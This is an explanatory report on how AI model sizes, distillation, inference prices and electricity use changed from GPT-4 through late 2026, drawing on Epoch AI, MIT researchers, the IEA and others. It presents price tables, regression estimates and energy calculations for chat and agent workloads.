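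Neither company had published model sizes, so Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, inferred them from speed and price. Chips have to read a model's active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware.

| Model | Output speed (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
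| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil then calculated how fast and how cheaply a provider could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o's speed and price, allowing for some profit. He warned that this result could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate for Claude is weaker, because a very efficient provider might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 at Claude's speed and price without a loss. The lower figure therefore assumes that Anthropic was charging well above cost. Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 supports the idea that newer models can be smaller than GPT-4 without being worse, since it has 70 billion parameters and did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

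Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled both models from larger ones, but he also gave other explanations. One was longer training. Until 2023, developers mostly chose the model size that reached a given ability with the least training computing. Once many millions of people were using the models, it became cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more text than that rule recommends, because each answer then costs less. Meta did this with Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version took far more computing to train than the Llama 2 version of the same size. Another explanation was the Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, which showed that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Finally, developers had begun to spend computing on long reasoning and on generating training data, and smaller models do both more cheaply. Erdil didn't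 estimate how much each cause contributed, so the roughly eightfold reduction from GPT-4 to GPT-4o can't be used to measure what distillation saves.

He expected models to stop shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that model sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

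OpenAI and Anthropic still don't publish sizes, but speeds and prices from late 2026 suggest that the largest models have grown again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 52 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* gives 65 for Anthropic's flagship at the time. DataNorth AI's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* lists both at $50 per million output tokens. Both are about as slow as GPT-4 Turbo and more expensive, even though chips have improved, as one would expect if they were at least as large as GPT-4.

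Price is the weaker half of this evidence because companies can choose to charge more. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also unclear from the 2026 figures whether the growth came as early as Erdil predicted. Small models remained available in the meantime. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, for $10 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-4o in 2024.

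### Savings across many abilities

In April 2026, Epoch AI reviewed whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up, partly by training on the leaders' output. For the models distilled from R1, it found that distillation saved several times the original training compute on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The two savings differ too much for either to be quoted as the general figure.

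Epoch AI's standard for keeping broad ability is that a model retains about 95% of the original's performance across a range of subjects. The six models distilled from R1 show that this is hard to meet. The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH with a fifth of the computing per token, but none of the six keeps 95% on either AIME or GPQA. The best GPQA result is 91% of R1's score, from the 70-billion-parameter model, which takes more computing than R1.

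Distillation may be able to do more than DeepSeek's distilled models show, because DeepSeek trained them on a fairly small set of examples and without reinforcement learning. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens of it, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models.

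Two other cases in the review suggest larger savings. In one, Olmo 3, a family of openly published models, did better on several benchmarks than the best open models of its size, with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation saved. The saving also applies only to training, because a model trained on fewer tokens costs just as much to run as any other model of its size.

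The other case is GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI sold alongside GPT-5. Its speed suggests it had several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. When people compared the two models' answers without a long list of test questions to guide them, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI thinks this result somewhat understates the gap, since the mini models do considerably worse on some other benchmarks. Many everyday questions are also easy enough for both models to answer well, which pushes votes toward an even split.

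Epoch AI concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. A company can also prevent competitors from distilling its best model by keeping it private or selling it only to selected customers, which leaves competitors with no output to train on.

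### Flagships and small models in late 2026

Current prices show how much a customer saves by choosing a smaller model from the same company. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten tests. The last column gives the average cost of running the model on one of the index's tasks.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
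| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | not given | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 53 | about $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | 38 | not given |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 17 | $0.21 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price, and independent tests largely support this. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts Sol one point behind Astra on the general index and two points behind on a separate programming index. Sol's cost per task is 4.5 times lower, a little less than the fivefold difference in token prices, so it probably uses somewhat more tokens for the same work.

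The gap was much larger among Anthropic's models. Sonnet 5 costs the same per token as Sol but scores 15 points below Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable at about 40% of the cost, which implies that Fable costs roughly $8 per task. Haiku 4.5 costs almost 40 times less than that, but its score is less than a third of Fable's. Part of that gap comes from Haiku's age, because Anthropic released it two weeks after Sonnet 4.5, which is from an earlier generation than Sonnet 5.

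A gap between two models can also close quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol a week after it went on sale, scoring four points higher and cutting the cost per task by 31%. OpenAI has since released newer versions of both models, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

None of these prices isolates the effect of distillation. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited its September price cuts to improvements in inference and caching (storing work on text the model has already read). The company has said it trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, which may or may not include distillation.

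DeepSeek's prices are easier to interpret because the company publishes its models' sizes. Franzen's price table lists V4-Pro at $0.66 for input and $1.98 for output outside peak hours, and V4.1-Flash at $0.15 and $0.60. Pro is 4.4 times as expensive for input and 3.3 times as expensive for output. It has 3.8 times as many active parameters as the original V4-Flash, so if V4.1-Flash is the same size as its predecessor, the price ratios are close to the size ratio. The original Flash had its own full training, which shows that a company can offer a cheap small model without distilling a large one.

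### What small models lose

Small models are worst at recalling facts. A fact about one protein or minor politician takes up room in the model's parameters but helps with very few questions, while a method for solving equations is useful in thousands of problems. A student trained on its teacher's answers is also trained only on the facts that appear in those answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. The R1 students' losses on GPQA fit this pattern, although GPQA also tests reasoning. Their equally large losses on AIME show that hard reasoning suffers too.

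Better training can recover some of the loss. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8 percentage points more questions correctly than GPT-6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, at the same list price for new input and output. The hallucination rate, or how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know, fell from 60% to 54%. On OpenAI's own test, built from conversations in which users had reported mistakes, GPT-6 Sol made about half as many errors as its predecessor and came close to Astra, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). A small model also needs less stored knowledge when the facts are in the prompt or it can search for them.

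Distilled models also lose reliability on tasks unlike the ones developers test. If the prompts a company chooses for distillation resemble well-known benchmarks, the student's scores will overstate its general ability. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more prone to this than others. The experiment with 920 AIME problems is evidence against this, since training on mathematics also helped with science questions. But those questions came from GPQA, another popular benchmark with short, checkable answers, so success there reveals little about how a model would handle, say, a long project with unclear instructions.

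Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings. A company that relies on distillation therefore still has to build environments for that training and pay to run it.

Small models, however, have trouble improving through reinforcement learning alone. When DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics later did better, reaching 22.3%, but that is less than half the score of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Small models seem to do best when they first train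 on a teacher model's outputs and then undergo reinforcement learning, the order the Qwen team used.

### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that a small model that keeps most of a flagship's ability across many kinds of work costs three to five times less per task. GPT-6.1 Sol is near the top of that range, DeepSeek's size and price ratios fall within it, and Epoch AI's "several-fold" is compatible with it. The estimate covers the whole difference between a large and a small model, and distillation's share of that difference is unknown. Sonnet 5 shows that a fivefold lower price per token doesn't guarantee a small loss of ability.

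Larger savings are realistic for narrow work that doesn't require a model to recall many facts, such as summarizing a document or extracting names and dates from it. OpenAI recommends Luna, which costs a hundredth as much per token as Astra, for such work. Moderately difficult mathematics problems also qualify, especially if a program can check the answers and send the failures to a larger model.

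Some claimed hundredfold savings come from comparing a new small model with an older large one. For example, OpenAI reports that Luna matches GPT-5.6 Sol on its factuality test at about a hundredth of the cost. The saving is real for anyone still using the older model, but some of it comes from a generation of improvements in training and inference other than distillation.

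## How fast is the cost of using AI falling, and why?

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it answered 33% of GPQA's science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI collected these prices, which blend three parts input with one part output because companies charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

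The average market price is a poor guide to this kind of change. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median posted price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. But the models on sale in 2026 include many small, cheap ones and some that can do far more than any sold in 2023, so the two medians are prices for different products.

### Holding ability constant

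Epoch AI's method has three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA.
2. Each time a model reaches that score at a lower price than any earlier model, record the date and the price.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the recorded prices. If the natural logarithm falls by b per year, the price falls by a factor of e^b per year.

For GPT-4's score on GPQA, the record prices were:

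| Date | Cheapest model with at least GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

From the first row to the last, the price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold per year. The fitted line falls more steeply, from $53 to $0.08, which gives the 40-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI reports. The decline was uneven, with the price falling 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024 but only 8% in the next seven months.

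Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, based on several scores on each of six benchmarks. The slowest trends are for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo and cover about a year and a half. The fastest, at 900-fold, is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA. That yearly rate is extrapolated from four models released within seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12.

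A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million in December 2025. The newer model's tokens were roughly three times as expensive, but the test cost about a third as much to run. An index of token prices would have recorded this saving as a price increase. Such an index can also understate the cost of a reasoning model, which may have a low price per token but generate many more tokens.

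### The price of running a whole benchmark

In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running whole benchmarks. They recovered old token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider's price for each model. They multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it on GPQA, AIME practice papers and the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. The GPQA data has 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench has only 21 prices for 19 models.

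For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where price is the cost of running the benchmark once. The term β₁ captures how much more a better score costs at any given time. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score, so a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, every year.

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. Without it, the last few points on a nearly solved test would count as a trivial improvement in the equation.

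The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious customer wouldn't choose it. The next table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses. Open models are those whose parameters anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open models | All models | All open models |
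|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.8-fold (2.1–6.8) | 1.2-fold (0.6–2.4) |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 7.0-fold (3.7–13.2) | 2.7-fold (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | not enough data | 1.6-fold (0.4–6.9) | not enough data |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall in price per year. For software repair, the interval is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all.

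The trend depends a good deal on which models are included. Leaving out newer models that are worse value than older ones makes it look steeper. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers often build models for goals other than scoring well cheaply on these tests, such as speed, so a poor result for the average model doesn't mean that technical progress is slow. The first column is therefore the better guide for customers who shop around, while the last two show that a typical new model improved on price much less.

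### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI has since begun pricing whole tasks as well. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter from 2023, or 13-fold per year. A summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), puts the yearly fall at 16- to 19-fold for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games.

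Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with time. Soon after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of reaching that score is falling 75-fold per year. Two years later, it is falling 4.7-fold per year. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering an ability, and that competitors and better technology then quickly bring the price down.

This slowdown probably explains much of the spread between estimates. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, the price fell 31-fold per year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Models have mostly reached the high scores only recently, so a study that tracks those scores measures the steep early part of the decline. Epoch AI's 900-fold figure likewise starts from GPT-4o's release.

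Other researchers have measured the cost of getting a correct answer, or cost-of-pass, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite Erol and colleagues (2025), who found that this cost fell 24.5-fold per year on a set of 500 competition problems and 3.2-fold per year on the harder AIME. Both tests are in mathematics, so the rate can vary more than sevenfold within one subject.

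Economists who apply the methods of official price statistics get much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and fitted

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

to the list prices of 496 models. The equation resembles the one that Gundlach and colleagues used, but it gives each month its own price level instead of assuming a constant rate of decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% per year, or 1.7-fold. Depending on the benchmarks used and on how Zhu treated errors in the capability scores, the estimate ranged from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold.

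Zhu's index counts every listed model equally, however few people use it. A similar calculation for 2025 found a 7-fold fall in prices across 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Weighting the models by the tokens they processed raised that to about 22-fold. Both figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest prices fell faster for the models customers used more. The slow headline figure also comes from a period when most of the abilities being priced were no longer new.

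*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used OpenRouter data up to October 2026 and found that the cost of using AI at constant quality fell by about 70% (3.3-fold) per year.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
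| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark, on best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens on one marketplace | 2024 to October 2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens from all benchmarked models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

A 5-fold to 13-fold fall in cost per year is the most relevant range for a customer who wants a fixed ability and is willing to change models, because it accounts for the number of tokens a task needs. The range is uncertain for work unlike a benchmark, because cheap new models trained on material close to the tests can score higher than their ability on other work would justify. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the main estimate of the price decline fell from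 40% to 29% per year.

Customers who stay with the same model save very little. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% per year. On OpenRouter, developers of closed models changed a model's price in fewer than 5% of months. Nearly all the savings come from new models, and many buyers switch to them. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within about twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from other companies.

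### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Prices can fall because chips improve, because providers accept smaller profits, or because models need less computing for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes using open models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Falling prices for open models should therefore mostly reflect better technology. If prices for other models fall faster, the difference should mostly reflect shrinking profit margins.

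They assumed that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% per year, a factor of 1.43. They divided the open-model trend by this hardware factor and called the result algorithmic progress. The table below applies this method to their results for best-value models. The competition factor is the trend for all models divided by the trend for open models. Multiplying the hardware, algorithmic and competition factors gives the total in each row.

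| Benchmark | Hardware | Algorithmic progress | Competition | Total yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 5.3-fold |
| AIME practice papers | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 11.7-fold |

Algorithmic progress is the largest factor in both rows, at about 3-fold per year. The two tests give similar estimates, but each has a 90% interval of roughly 1.5 to 7 or 8. Using a newer hardware figure would lower the algorithmic factor only slightly, to about 3.1. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% per year since 2023.

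The estimate for competition is weaker. Companies that keep their models private may also have better methods than those that publish them, an advantage this approach would count as competition. The opposite problem arises if providers of open models sell below cost or charge extra for speed. In an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that many providers still price for fast responses, so they used the cheapest provider of each model to reduce the effect.

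That analysis instead compared what models of different ages cost to run in mid-2025, when all of them ran on current chips, so better hardware couldn't explain why the newer ones were cheaper. For each year later that an open model was released, the price at a given score was 3 to 12 times lower, depending on the method. The low end agrees with *The Price of Progress*, while the high end suggests that its 3-fold estimate could be too low.

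The causes also differ in how long they can last. Competition can't push prices much below cost. Gains from chips arrive in bursts, and Epoch AI found almost no improvement in performance per dollar until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. Models may eventually become too small to do demanding work, however well developers train them, according to Epoch AI's discussion of inference costs.

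### What algorithmic progress includes

The 3-fold figure includes the effects of distillation, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and better software for running models. Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Epoch AI measured distillation's share. If none of the other changes made models more expensive to run, distillation contributed at most about 3-fold per year. Distilling the same teacher into the same size of student again would save nothing more, so distillation can lower prices repeatedly only because developers keep producing better teachers.

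The LessWrong analysis groups the technical changes by what they reduce. Distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, and training a small model on more or better text all reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given score.

In *The Price of Progress*, the best-value open models at medium and high scores were mostly mixtures of experts. Models that use all their parameters were still better value at the lowest scores, but none of them answered more than about 60% of GPQA questions correctly. Many of the mixture-of-experts models were also newer and had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the design.

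Other changes reduce the cost per active parameter, mainly by making better use of the chips. A chip often spends more time fetching a model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic with them. Running several requests together lets the chip fetch the parameters once and use them for every request.

Memory limits how many requests a model can handle at once. While writing an answer, the model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, this cache can take up a lot of memory. Compressing it makes room for more requests. Paged attention also saves memory by storing the cache in small blocks wherever there is space, instead of reserving one large area for an answer that may turn out to be short.

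In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts four of them, it has produced four tokens after fetching its parameters only once. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so there is less data to fetch. It can reduce accuracy if taken too far.

Models can also use fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. This lowers the price of a task without changing the price per token, so it shows up only in studies that price whole tasks.

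### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year. Token prices were generally falling at the time, but the record-holders were larger and wrote much longer reasoning. In their example, if the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, a record score costs 10 times as much. The estimated rise comes from very few models, with seven results on GPQA and five on each of the other two tests.

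Some of the improvement in scores therefore came from spending more. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the yearly rise in scores twice, once ignoring cost and once holding it constant:

logit(score) = α + β × time + error

logit(score) = α + β′ × time + γ × log(price) + error

For the best-value models on GPQA, β was 1.30 and β′ was 0.68. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise within a year to about 79%, or to only 66% if the budget stayed the same. About half of the measured progress on GPQA was therefore associated with higher spending. On the AIME exams and SWE-bench, the shares were only about 15% and 19%. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those tests, since it can improve a model without directly making each token more expensive.

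The link between spending and scores is a correlation, and it depends on which models are included. Among the seven record results on GPQA, controlling for price did not change the trend. Seven results are too few to be conclusive, especially since prices rose over time among them.

The price of a given level of AI ability can fall while the price of the best available ability rises. Which trend affects a user depends on the work. A company that uses AI to sort customer emails can move to a cheaper model every few months. A company that always wants the best AI model for programming may pay more per task every year, although it also gets harder tasks done.

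### How much of the saving is energy?

A 10-fold fall in price doesn't mean a 10-fold fall in electricity use, because smaller profit margins lower prices without saving energy. Cheaper chips save energy only if they also do more calculations per watt-hour, which performance per dollar doesn't measure. Algorithmic progress usually does save energy, because a model that needs fewer calculations or keeps chips busier needs fewer chip-hours. Based on the figures in *The Price of Progress*, algorithmic progress would cut electricity per task at constant ability roughly 3-fold per year. Any gains in the chips' energy efficiency would reduce it further.

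Direct measurements suggest a smaller effect. In *Intelligence per watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how much useful work models running on local devices do for the power they draw. With hardware held constant, efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues cite this 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own 3-fold estimate, but theirs is a yearly rate.

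Google reported a far larger improvement in August 2025, when it said that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. It credited most of the reduction to changes in its models and software, and a smaller part to keeping its machines busier. The figure is a useful measure of the energy a typical prompt uses, but it doesn't hold the model's ability constant. Moving everyday questions to a smaller model would lower the energy per prompt even if that model did worse on hard problems. The median also barely reflects the few prompts that set off long reasoning, which may account for a large part of total energy use.

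### Did prices keep falling in 2026?

Token prices at constant capability stopped falling in the first half of 2026, according to Zhu's index. The index rose by about 5% from January to July, though the margin of error includes a fall of 17%. Nearly all of the decline since January 2025 came in steps as cheap new models appeared, including DeepSeek's R1 and the small versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price of a completed task, but this result is weak evidence because it applies token counts measured in mid-2026 to earlier months and covers few of the cheapest models in Epoch AI's data.

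Epoch AI's figures show that customers who looked for the cheapest option saved a lot over the same period. One of OpenAI's o3 models, released in January 2025, cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, over 700 times less. This is an extreme case, since GPQA is one of the tests developers target most and the starting price was for a brand-new ability. Still, the average price of tokens can stay flat while particular tasks become much cheaper.

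By August, *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) described strong price competition. OpenAI cut the prices of its smaller models in September.

Even so, computing remained scarce. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to a November guide listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*. Anthropic was paying extra for computing on short contracts. The clearest price increase was at the top of the market, with GPT-6 Astra, but scarce computing is only one possible reason. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

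## Why does electricity use rise while each task gets cheaper?

The electricity that AI uses to handle requests is the product of three numbers:

electricity used = number of tasks × tokens per task × energy per token

Better chips and methods lower the energy used per token, but total electricity use still rises if the number of tasks and the tokens per task together grow faster than energy per token falls. For example, if a service's energy per token falls to a third in a year while its average task uses ten times as many tokens, each task uses about 3.3 times as much electricity.

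| | Tasks per day | Tokens per task | Energy per task | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.3 Wh | 300 kWh |
| Second year | 1 million | 10,000 | 1 Wh | 1,000 kWh |
| Second year, with twice the tasks | 2 million | 10,000 | 1 Wh | 2,000 kWh |

A 1,000-token request takes 0.1 Wh in the second year, a third of what it took before. But the average request now takes 1 Wh, because people are asking for longer tasks. Studies of falling costs measure the 1,000-token request rather than the average one, on which the electricity bill depends.

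Energy per token also varies within a service, depending on the model and whether it is processing new text, revisiting earlier text or generating output. Training uses additional electricity.

### From a chat message to an agent

A simple text question uses about 0.3 Wh. Our World in Data cites figures of 0.34 Wh from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 0.3 Wh from Epoch AI. Google's figure is close, at 0.24 Wh. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 Wh each, that many prompts every day for a year would use 0.31 TWh, as much as training Grok 4 once is estimated to have used.

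Longer requests use far more electricity. Epoch AI estimated that a question accompanied by 7,500 words of text uses 2.5 Wh, and one accompanied by 75,000 words uses 40 Wh.

An AI agent works through a task in steps, calling a model again and again and using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment in between. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) estimated the electricity that GPUs use for several kinds of request:

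| Request | GPU electricity |
|---|---|
| Text answer without reasoning | 0.05 Wh |
| Text answer with reasoning | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent request without reasoning | 1.14 Wh |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 Wh |

All four figures are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Turning on reasoning multiplies the energy used for a text answer by about 150 and for an agent request by 44.

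The IEA calculated the agent figures rather than measuring them, scaling up the energy of text answers by the number of tokens an agent would need over an assumed four to six calls to the model. The text figures come from a benchmark that runs open models under standard conditions, and a commercial provider could probably use less energy. The agent figures also cover only the GPUs. If GPUs take 40% to 60% of a data center's electricity, an agent request with reasoning uses roughly 80 to 125 Wh in total.

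The IEA estimates that generating a high-resolution image uses about ten times as much energy as a short text query, and generating a video uses hundreds to thousands of times as much.

### Why agents process so many tokens

The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's count of the tokens he used in eight weeks of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to about 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens, or roughly 2.9 million tokens per prompt. An ordinary chat exchange uses about 1,000.

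The model's output made up only 0.4% of the tokens, while about 96% were earlier text that the model was reprocessing. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the agent has to resend the whole record of the work so far, including instructions, files, commands and results.

The total therefore grows much faster than the number of steps. Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,500 more. Over n steps the model reads

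20,000 × n + 1,500 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

A 50-step session processes 2.8 million tokens, and a 100-step session processes 9.4 million. The longer session contains only about 170,000 different tokens, so the model processes each one 55 times on average. Hausfather's median session was similar, with more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens.

With a key-value cache, rereading old text takes less energy than reading it for the first time, though the chip still has to fetch the stored results. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, and Hausfather assumed that they also use a tenth of the energy. If so, cached text would still account for about 85% of the energy used for reading in the 100-step example.

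Hausfather's best estimate is 170 kWh for the eight weeks, or 150 Wh per prompt. By that estimate, each prompt used about 600 times the energy of Google's median chat prompt but involved 2,900 times as many tokens, so the average token took about a fifth as much energy. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, because Anthropic doesn't publish its energy use per token and Hausfather had to rely on three outside methods.

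He is also an unusually heavy user. He cites another estimate of 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session, compared with 600 Wh for his own. The sessions differ mainly in length, with 592,000 tokens in the median session and around ten million in his.

Agents can also raise the number of tasks, because a person can type only so many questions a day, while an agent can keep working when nobody is waiting for the answer. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use only 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes a scenario in which a billion people have ten agents each, and every agent makes 1,000 requests a day at 0.2 Wh per request. Those agents would use 730 TWh a year, one and a half times what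 all data centers used in 2025.

### The world's total

Data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 70 TWh (17%) more than in 2024, while the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Sites that focus on AI accounted for roughly three quarters of the increase, as their electricity use grew by 50% to 155 TWh.

These totals are estimates. Our World in Data notes that S&P Global's figure for 2025 is about 60% higher than the IEA's. Cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, explains almost two thirds of the gap, and different methods probably explain the rest.

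Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50%, which allows an estimate of how much more work AI did. If models needed a third of the computing for the same result and chips did 30% to 40% more calculations per watt, energy per task fell to about a quarter, so the amount of work must have grown about sixfold. With the slower efficiency gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured on local devices, it would have grown three- to fourfold. Both estimates are rough, because some of the electricity went to training and many older chips were still running.

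The IEA gives a much faster rate of improvement, with energy per task falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the amount of work would have had to grow 15-fold to account for the rise in electricity use, in a year when major providers reported three times as many users and five times as much revenue. A gain that large, like Google's 33-fold reduction, probably comes from comparing models of different ability.

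Chat uses little of data centers' electricity. The IEA points out that even 10 billion queries a day would take less than 1% of it, so companies must intend most of their planned capacity for other uses, such as training, video, agents or business software. None of the companies that publish energy figures per query has said how it will divide that capacity. The IEA also concludes that inference now uses clearly more energy than training, but it gives no breakdown.

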